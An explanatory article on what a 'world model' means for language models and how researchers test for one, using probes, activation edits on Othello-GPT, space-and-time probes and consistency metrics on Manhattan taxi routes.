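# What "world model" means for a language model, and how to test whether it can plan several steps ahead

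## States, consequences and choices: the terms of the question

In artificial intelligence research, a world model is something inside a system that stands in for part of the world, so that the system can consult it instead of the world itself. The term is older than large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they have made it contentious. Developers train these networks to continue text, yet the networks can also answer questions about places, play board games and write plans, and researchers disagree about why. In the essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts the views of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Sutskever holds that a large network trained to predict the next word "is learning a world model". LeCun attributes the success of language models to something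 closer to retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a generative model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Part of the disagreement about world models is over what the term means. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was "not clear what people are actually arguing about". Discussions of planning have the same problem. A model may write a good move because it has worked out where the move leads, or because similar moves usually follow similar positions in its training text, and we can't tell which from the move alone.

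### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, often several dozen. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer revises each token's vector, using the vectors of earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. It may hold information about the state of a game or a room, but it is not itself that state. After the final layer, the network converts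 the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next token. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with many steps that each depend on the one before may not fit. Many models produce written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, before they answer. This eases the limit because the model can write down an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next forward pass. Later passes can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, so a model could in principle prepare something at one token and use it several tokens later without ever writing it down. Planning in this way is called latent planning. Readers can at least inspect a plan in written reasoning, although its presence does not prove that the model followed it.

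### Three rooms in a row

Three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row from left to right. A traveller starts in A and can move one room left (L) or right (R). Only R is possible from A, only L from C, and both from B. The records of such walks contain only the moves, such as "R R L R", and not the rooms. A language model trained on these records would have to continue the sequences of letters.

The state of a situation is everything about it that affects what can happen next. Here, the state is the room the traveller is in. The walks "R" and "R R L" both end in B, so exactly the same continuations are legal after either one. In chess, the state includes the positions of the pieces and also facts the board doesn't show, such as whose turn it is and whether the king has already moved, since a king that has moved may not castle.

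The transition function is the rule for how states change. For a state s and an action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. In the three rooms the rule is short:

| Present room | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| A | not allowed | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | not allowed |

Each allowed move has one outcome, with probability 1. If the door between B and C jammed one time in ten, choosing R in B would lead to C with probability 0.9 and leave the traveller in B with probability 0.1.

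A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the task and the history of what the agent has observed and done, and returns a probability for each action. A language model's next-token probabilities fit this definition if tokens count as actions. In the traveller example, the policy determines which action the traveller takes in B, and the transition function determines where that action leads.

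*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats a basic goal as a set of acceptable outcomes plus a time condition (now, at the next step, or eventually). Sub-goals in a fixed order make a longer goal, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. "Reach C" has depth one, and "reach C, then return to A" has depth two. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to achieve a goal. It is valid if every action is legal when it is taken and the whole sequence achieves the goal. For the trip to C and back, R R L L is valid. R R R L fails because the third move, right from C, is illegal, and R R L fails because it ends in B, although every move is legal.

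### Reading hidden states and changing them

Hidden states are unlabeled numbers. To find out whether they carry some fact, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that takes a hidden state as input and outputs the fact. For the three rooms, they would run the network on many walks, record the hidden state at the last letter of each, train the probe to predict the room on some of the walks, and test it on the others. The probe is usually linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the numbers. Researchers keep it simple because a more powerful probe might work out the room from the letters by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

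Even a simple probe shows only that the information is there. As Li and colleagues point out, a linear map has a great deal of freedom when hidden states are long, and it may pick out some aspect of the world that the later layers never use. Researchers therefore also intervene on the network. In a classic case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network of an older design to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit, or neuron, tracked whether the reviewer was pleased as well as the best sentiment predictors of the time did. When the researchers held that unit at zero while the network wrote, human labellers judged the text negative, and when they held it at one, the labellers judged it positive. The unit affected the tone, though it did not by itself determine the next character. Later researchers questioned its role in prediction, with results that Li and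 colleagues consider unclear.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input. Suppose an experimenter runs a network on "R", which ends in room B, and on "R R", which ends in room C. After "R R" only L is legal, so a well-trained network gives R a probability close to zero. The experimenter then copies the hidden state at the last letter of "R" over the hidden state at the last letter of "R R", at the same layer, and runs the remaining layers. If the copied state encodes the room and the network uses that information, the probability of R should rise. Both walks end in the same letter, so the letter cannot explain the change. But the walks differ in length, and the patch also copies any information about length in the hidden state, so experimenters need to choose input pairs carefully. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that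 a transformer may write and read the same information at several layers, so a patch may have to change more than one of them to have an effect.

### Three abilities that come apart

Knowing the current state, predicting what an action will do, and choosing an action for its later consequences are separate abilities. A lamp that lights up in whichever room the traveller occupies records the state perfectly but predicts nothing. Mitchell retells a scale of models that Jacob Andreas of MIT illustrates with the solar system. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will stand relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but showing how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

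The distinction between record and prediction is less clear for text predictors. If a network's hidden states identified the room after every legal walk, an experimenter could append an L to the input, apply the probe again and read off where L leads. The network would, in effect, contain the transition function. But the experimenter has supplied the hypothetical move, and a probe for the current room cannot show whether the network itself evaluates both L and R before choosing one.

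Many systems predict without choosing actions. GraphCast, a weather model, forecasts the atmosphere by repeatedly feeding its own predictions back in, but it does not select actions. For that reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, classifies it as a simulator rather than an agent's world model.

Nor does an agent that predicts well have to look far. Say the traveller stands in B with three moves left. One coin lies in C, and A holds the key to a chest in C with ten more. A myopic traveller, one who goes by the next step only, moves R, takes the coin, and has too few moves left to fetch the key and come back. A traveller with a planning horizon of three moves goes L, R, R and collects eleven. Both may predict every single move correctly. (The state has grown in the meantime: it now includes the key, the coins and the moves that remain.)

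Finally, a system can make good choices without looking ahead when it chooses. In the plain version of the rooms, a table with two lines, "in A, go R" and "in B, go R", always brings the traveller to C. With a longer table listing the best reply to every position, a player could play tic-tac-toe without mistakes. Whoever compiled the table had to work out consequences, but the player does not need to. Li and colleagues make a similar point about prediction. They note that a table of move sequences could give the next tic-tac-toe board without error, but find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

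Training can produce habits of this sort without anyone compiling a table by hand. Richard Sutton compared learning with and without planning in a maze of six by nine cells, described in the 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The program earned a reward only on entering the goal cell. One version learned only by trial and error. Others also learned a world model and used it to generate 10 or 100 imaginary moves for every real one. The version with 100 had generally found the best route by its fourth trip, while the version without planning had learned only the final step by halfway through its second trip. With practice, however, the trial-and-error learner's path also became much shorter. The planning versions used their imaginary moves to improve a policy, which then chose each real move by reacting to the current cell.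 Sutton's later summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes execution as "fully reactive", with no planning between perception and action. An observer who sees a program walk straight to the goal therefore cannot tell from the walk alone whether it learned with a world model or whether it is looking ahead.

### One name, several uses

The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by modelling. He used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter, even if it looks different. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, consisted of pulleys on levers, but it combined oscillations so that the result followed the height of the tide. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality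 and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. His account therefore combined the abilities to represent states, predict consequences and choose actions.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from rewards, gave the phrase its technical meaning. The world model in Sutton's programs had to mimic the "one-step input-output behavior" of the world. It took a state and an action as input and returned the next state and a reward. Methods that learn or plan with such a model are called model-based, and the others are called model-free. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that one doubter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had decided by the late 1980s that "the world is its own best model". Deep neural networks, which can learn to approximate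 an environment from experience, later revived the idea.

The label has since spread to systems that do only part of this work. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, traces the confusion to the loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state, and the agent receives a new and usually partial observation. Video generators output observations, physics simulators states, and robot planners actions, and people call all of them world models. The survey *World Models* (2026) objects that a video generator can be called a world model with no explicit notion of action, while a small model that supports real planning may be considered too narrow. Researchers who study the insides of networks use the phrase for a record of the world in the hidden states, whether or not the network uses it to simulate anything.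 In work on AI agents, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the phrase can refer to simulation in text, for example of how a website will respond.

Plain text predictors can be called world models because text describes events. Zhu observes that training on these descriptions can teach several kinds of prediction at once, depending on what a passage states and what it leaves open. After "From B she went left and came to room", the right next word is the consequence of an action. After "She was in B and wanted to reach C, so she went", it is a choice. After "She got from B to C, so she must have gone", it is the action that caused a known change. The dispute is over whether a model that completes all three has learned about rooms or about sentences describing rooms.

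Three definitions of a world model are exact enough to test on a language model. The state-representation criterion, which follows Li and colleagues, requires the model's internal activations to hold a record of the current state that can be read by simple means and that affects its output. The output-consistency criterion, which follows *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), requires the continuations the model accepts to match those the true states allow. The action-effect criterion of Richens and colleagues requires the model to hold an accurate approximation of the transition function. In the three-room example, the first test is to search the hidden states for B after "R R L", the second is to confirm that the model accepts the same continuations there as after "R", and the third is to check whether it has the information that L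 leads from C to B. A model could meet all three criteria and still not plan, because none requires it to choose one move for the sake of a later one.

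## First view: a world model is a usable internal record of the current state

Under the state-representation criterion, even the lamp that lights up in the traveller's room could count as a world model, as long as another part of the system responds to it. Li and colleagues deliberately made the criterion this weak because they wanted conditions that an experimenter could check on an actual network. Much of their paper is about the less obvious problem of how to exclude networks that would meet the criterion for uninteresting reasons.

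### The definition

The definition separates the world from the data that some process of observation records about it. The network receives only this data. The experimenter then examines the network's hidden states at a chosen layer.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the building and the traveller |
| α | the observation function, which turns the world into data | writing down a letter for each move |
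| X | the input | "R R L" |
| f₁ | the network's computation up to the cut | the lower layers |
| Z | the hidden states at the cut | lists of numbers, one list per letter |
| f₂ | the computation after the cut | the upper layers |
| Y | the output | the probabilities of L and R |
| M | a simplified version of the world | the room's number: A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 |
| φ₁ | the modelling function from W to M | looking to see which room the traveller is in |
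| g | the map from Z to M | a linear probe |

The hidden states contain the world model M if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where ∘ means "applied after". This means that two routes from the world to M must give the same answer. For example, after the walk "R R L", a person who looks into the building finds the traveller in room 1. Someone who sees only the letters, runs the lower layers on them and applies the probe should also get 1. Real networks make errors, so in practice the two routes only need to agree to a good approximation.

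Without a further restriction, every network would count as having a world model, because an experimenter could choose an arbitrarily complicated function g and call its output the model. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. For g, this usually means linear functions. "Simple" is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody has a mathematical description of, say, the people who write product reviews. In such cases they settle for functions that a person can describe and apply, such as a human labeller's judgement of whether a reviewer was pleased.

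### Four further conditions

Even with simple functions, the three rooms are a poor test, because a linear probe could compute the room from the input letters without any network. The records contain only legal moves, so the room's number always equals the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a weighted sum of the letters. For "R R L" that is two minus one, or room B. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no function of the same simple kind can compute M directly from the input.

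The output gives the room away too. If the walks are random, a well-trained network assigns L a probability of 0 in A, one half in B and 1 in C, and doubling that probability yields the room's number. A network that performs this task perfectly has to carry the information somewhere just before its output, so finding it there is no discovery. The authors call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can recover M from the output. (They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.)

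Both faults disappear if L is made legal in A, where the traveller bumps into the wall and stays put. Changing the first letter of "L R L" to R now moves the end of the walk from A to B, but the same change to "L L L" leaves it in A. A weighted sum of the letters would change by the same amount both times, so it cannot give the room. Rooms A and B now also allow the same moves, so the output does not distinguish them. The distinction still matters for later predictions, because another R leads from A to B, where both moves are legal, but from B to C, where only L is. If a linear probe found the room in this network's hidden states, it would have found something the network had computed.

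Failures of the "learned" condition are easy to overlook in real data. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a whole system with n variables, so a network trained on such readings may seem to have discovered hidden variables that its input already contained. Counts of which words occur near each other likewise contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations.

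Comparing probes on inputs with probes on hidden states can also be unfair, since a longer list of numbers gives a linear probe more weights to adjust. Li and colleagues address this with a control from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The experimenter replaces the trained layers with a random function that produces lists of the same length, then trains the probe again. If the probe now fails, its earlier success depended on what the trained layers compute, not just on the number of weights in the probe.

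The upper layers may not use a record even if it passes these checks, so a further condition concerns its effect on the output. A world model is *causal* if its value predicts some varying aspect of the output, such as whether R counts as legal. The world model is *causally complete* if its value determines the entire output. The authors expect completeness only in small artificial tasks and doubt that anyone will find it in ChatGPT.

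Finally, a world model may be *local*, meaning that the equation holds only for some part of the world. The paper's example is a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas. They tuned a language model on English descriptions of actions in a narrow domain and found evidence that its hidden states tracked the situation those actions produced, but nothing suggested that the model used this record when processing other text. Similarly, a chatbot might keep track of three rooms while it reads about them but have no such record otherwise. The paper suggests that local models may be the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

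None of this involves actions. Li and colleagues say a test for whether a network simulates the results of actions would be extremely useful, but they leave that for later work and call their own criteria relatively weak. Because of the tic-tac-toe table, they also don't infer a world model from perfect accuracy. They observe that debates about world models are mostly about how a system gets its answers, because that affects whether it will keep getting them right in situations unlike its tests. Other researchers take the opposite approach and judge a model by the continuations it accepts.

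### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The definition generalises from an earlier experiment by some of the same people. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may therefore change colour several times because of moves made some distance away, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

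The team trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. It has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters, so it is tiny compared with chatbots. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing. Another learned from 20 million artificial games made up of random legal moves.

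On games it had not seen, the version trained on random play ranked an illegal move first 0.01 per cent of the time. The championship version did so 5.17 per cent of the time and an untrained network 93.29 per cent. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network on 20 million games that did not start with it. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

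The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Adding a layer to the probes made them far more accurate on the trained network but hardly any more accurate on the untrained one. If the more powerful probes had been reconstructing the board from the moves on their own, they should have succeeded on the untrained network too, because even random layers preserve some information about the moves.

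About a year after linear probes had failed on this network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly.

| Probe and labels | Lowest error at any layer, untrained network | Lowest error at any layer, trained on random games |
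|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer; black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

(The last row comes from Nanda and colleagues, who ran their own untrained baseline, so it is safer to compare across a row than down a column.)

The relabelling works because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" needs one set of rules instead of the two it would need for black and white. To recover "black" from "mine", a probe must also take into account whose turn it is and reverse its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum cannot do. This result supports the definition but also complicates it, because whether a network "has" a simple record depends on which simplified world M the experimenter looked for. A failed probe may only mean that the experimenter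 chose the wrong labels.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues edited the record to test whether the network uses it. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the hidden states at the last move until the probe's output showed a different disc there, then repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error.

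Over 1,000 cases, the network's choices differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are stronger evidence because the network cannot have memorized which moves follow boards that never arose in training. Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect with a much simpler edit. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

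Othello-GPT therefore meets most of the conditions, though not for every part of the board. Its record of who holds each occupied square counts as learned. Its record of which squares are empty does not, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list, and a linear function of the input can detect that. The record is emergent to the extent that different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so the output does not determine the board. The edits show that the record is also causal.

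The board record is not the only cause of the network's move predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the network's list of legal moves was first correct. From about the middle of the game, the list was sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and this happened more often as the game went on. Most of the remaining squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Editing the board record still worked at this stage, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine the record with other methods.

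Later experiments make it unlikely that the result was an accident of one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the 192 directions a linear probe uses, one for each pairing of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty", share a common structure. They built these directions from one code per square and one code per label, combined by multiplication. Their probe matched the linear probe's 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once.

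In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one version, a move turns over only the outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same sequence of moves can lead to different boards under the two sets of rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's record of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the networks did not keep a separate record for each game. In another pair, the rules were identical but the tokens for the squares were scrambled, and the two records matched closely after a single rotation of the hidden states. Because the two games used the tokens in unrelated ways, this match rules out the idea that the record merely reflects which tokens tend to occur together.

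### Is it only a bag of rules?

Probes and edits show that the network contains a record of the board, but not how the network computes it. The most serious objection to calling this record a world model comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues traced individual neurons and concluded that the network probably has no compact procedure for updating the board. It appears to have a great many small rules, each tied to particular squares. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also wrong in some positions, and later layers have to correct it.

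A person who understood Othello would apply the same trapping rule everywhere on the board. If the network had to learn the rule separately for each part of the board, its near-perfect record might come from thousands of narrow rules that happen to cover random play, and it could fail unpredictably in positions they don't cover.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how well this description fits the model's neurons. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. The tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a square legal. Excluding the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below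 a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, against 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the square legal. This suggests that the neurons affect the moves their rules describe, but in most cases the probability did not fall that far. The researchers infer that other mechanisms contribute, and cite a 2025 analysis by Maar of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which local rules do not describe.

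The decision trees also bear on the objection because their questions are about the board, such as whether E2 is mine or D1 is theirs. The trees worked about equally well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the one that probes read from the network. Neurons of this kind, which are most common in the sixth and seventh layers, turn a board into a set of legal moves. They apply local rules, but those rules need the record as their input.

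The architecture limits what rules the earlier layers can use to build the board. A person following a game updates the board after each move and starts the next update from the result. A transformer cannot do this within one forward pass because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has only eight. It has to work out the current board from all the moves more or less at once, using partial results from earlier positions. One reader who replied to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* had tried to devise the best procedure under these constraints and thought that a collection of local rules that add and subtract evidence might be close to it.

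Such rules do not refute a world model under the state-representation criterion. The criterion requires f₁ to produce a record that a simple function can read, and f₂ to respond to that record, but it does not restrict how f₁ produces it. If a thousand local rules together yield the right board, and the rest of the network uses that board, the rules describe how this network builds its world model. The evidence would count against the record if editing the board left the moves unchanged, or if the rules mapped the list of moves directly to the legal replies. Something like the second case may happen late in the game. Li and colleagues allow for this mixture and say that in such cases the world model explains only part of the system's behaviour.

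The rules are evidence against a stronger claim, which enthusiasts sometimes draw from the same experiments, that the network has captured Othello the way a short program would. If it had, it should perform equally well in every position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game proceeds, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. That is small, but a short program would make no such errors.

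A second objection is that the record may be of little use for learning new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello and then on small new tasks, in which every board was randomly labeled 0 or 1. If a network relies on the board position to learn these tasks, it should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position and should often give different answers when the positions differ. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first measure, about the same as one without that training (0.71), and 0.62 on the second, compared with 0.84. The networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal.

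This result is compatible with the probe results but limits what they show. A network can represent the full board in its hidden states even if features closer to its output, such as the set of legal moves, have more influence on what it learns next. The board is usable in the sense that the network uses it for the task it was trained on, but the network may not use it when the task changes.

### Chess and ordinary language

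Studies of chess models provide similar evidence. Before the Othello work, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy and seemed to follow the position, but they did not examine the form of any internal record. Chawla and colleagues cite later work by Adam Karvonen (2024) that found board-tracking representations in chess-trained models comparable to those in Othello-GPT. Whether such networks also represent future positions is a separate question.

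Training data matter more than the choice of game. Othello-GPT's record of the board is clearest when the model is trained on 20 million random games, which reach all kinds of positions. The best two-layer probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares in that version, compared with 9.4 per cent in the version trained on championship games. The championship version had less than a hundredth as much data, so we can't tell whether the higher error came from having fewer games or from the narrower range of expert play. Ordinary text is more like championship games than random ones, in that people mostly write about what tends to happen rather than the full range of possibilities.

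For general language models, the best-known evidence concerns places and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates and the figures' years of death. The probes explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 79 to 84 per cent in years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model.

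Li and colleagues doubted that these results met the "learned" condition, because word counts already contain some geography. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, put the doubt to the test. He ran the same probes on static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise which words occur near a given word and that stay the same in every sentence. For a name of several words he simply averaged the vectors. These averages explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent in years of death. Vectors assigned to whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, did better still:

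| Source of the numbers | Coordinates: variation explained | Median error | Year of death: variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for Wikipedia entries | 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89–90% | 758 km | 82% |

Llama-2 clearly places cities more precisely. But always guessing the average position of the correct country would explain 96 per cent of the variation, and the model's ordering of places within countries was weak. A probe that had found a map in the network should also work on a continent left out of its training. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent, the probe's predictions for it were worse than always guessing that continent's average position, whichever representation the probe used.

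*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that word vectors form maps and timelines if how often two places or dates appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are. It also finds these patterns in larger models. The paper adds that models use this geometry in their computations, so it can be useful even though it comes from word statistics.

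A more basic limitation of these probes is that the location of Paris does not change as the text proceeds, so it is not a state in the sense that matters for planning. A network could store every city's coordinates and still fail to track which room a traveller is in. A character's feelings are closer to a state. Barenholtz also discusses a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who could read the emotion of a character in a story from the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that these representations affected the model's behaviour, which static vectors cannot explain. The readings alone are weaker evidence, because static vectors were also enough to distinguish twelve emotions in similar stories that never named them. This is possible because a story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief.

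A convincing test in ordinary language would keep the words the same and vary the state. "She took the key out of the box and then moved the box to the cellar" leaves the key where the box used to be, while "She moved the box to the cellar and then took the key out of the box" leaves it in the cellar. The average of the word vectors is the same for both sentences, so a probe could tell them apart only by using something the network had computed from the order of events. Othello-GPT passes a test of this kind, because who holds a square depends on the order of the moves, but the experiments that probed for places and dates did not include one.

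## Second view: a world model shows in the continuations a model accepts

The output-consistency criterion concerns only which continuations a model accepts. Unlike probing, it requires no access to the network's hidden states and no guess about how they record the world. The experimenter does have to know which continuations the true states allow, so the method is best suited to worlds with complete rules.

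### Histories with the same future

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues studies worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite list of states, including a start state, a finite list of actions, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. The three rooms become an automaton if we add a "rejected" state. Every illegal move leads to this state, and no move leads out of it. A walk is then legal exactly when it ends in a room.

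Someone who saw only the legal walks could still work out the states by using the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) defines two histories x and y as equivalent if, for every continuation z, xz is legal exactly when yz is. The smallest automaton for a set of legal sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. "R" and "R R L" belong to the same group, but "R R" belongs to a different one because another R would be illegal after it.

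A model that matches the automaton should therefore accept the same continuations after any two walks that end in the same room (compression) and different ones after walks that end in different rooms (distinction). Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so "accept" needs a cut-off. In their main experiments, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

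### Scoring a faulty model by hand

Suppose a model of the three rooms starts with R and then always predicts the opposite of the last letter, with probability 1. Its prediction is always legal, because after an R the traveller is in B or C, where L is allowed, and after an L the traveller is in A or B, where R is allowed. This model would score 100 per cent on a test of whether the top prediction is legal, although it tracks only the last letter.

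The two metrics compare continuations that separate a first walk from a second. Let D_true be the set of continuations that are legal after the first walk but not after the second, and let S_true be the shortest of these, which remain legal after both walks until their last letter. D_model and S_model are the corresponding sets for what the model accepts. Then:

- precision = |S_model ∩ D_true| / |S_model|
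- recall = |S_true ∩ D_model| / |S_true|

S_true is empty when two walks lead to the same room, so recall is undefined. Precision counts as 1 if S_model is also empty. The table applies these definitions to the faulty model and lists true continuations of up to two letters.

| First walk | Second walk | S_true | S_model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R L R L (ends in A) | R R L L (A) | none | none | 1 | – |
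| R L R (B) | R R L (B) | none | L | 0 | – |
| R L R R (C) | R R L R (C) | none | none | 1 | – |
| R R (C) | R L (A) | L | L | 1 | 1 |
| R L (A) | R L R (B) | R R | R | 0 | 0 |
| R L R (B) | R R (C) | R | none | – | 0 |

The average compression precision is two thirds because the model fails in B, where it accepts L only if the traveller arrived from the left. Distinction recall is one third because the model correctly separates only A from C. It treats B and C alike when both walks end in R, and it separates A from B for the wrong reason, accepting R only in A although R is legal in both rooms.

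The next-step test is weak partly because it needs only one legal prediction per state. Checking every possible next token would not be enough either, because states can allow the same next moves and differ only later. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh is right until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, but its recall is 0 for every pair of different boards. So although Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-token predictions has recovered the automaton, a model with nearly perfect predictions may have recovered almost nothing.

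### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To apply the metrics to trained networks, Vafa and colleagues turned a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets into an automaton. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the ends of real taxi rides, a second on "noisy" shortest routes, computed after varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

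On pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, all three produced valid routes in 96 to 99 per cent of cases. The first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could usually read the current intersection from the hidden states, but the new metrics gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
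|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and every model made some errors. The random-walk model scored perfectly on the compression test when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but its score fell to 0.50 with longer continuations.

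The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a street only when a route could not be followed on real streets. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the model's map.

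In a further test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With a 1 per cent chance of such a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The share fell to 8 per cent when the chance of a detour was 10 per cent, and to zero when it was 50 per cent. Even with a 50 per cent chance of a detour, 97 per cent of the random-walk model's routes were valid.

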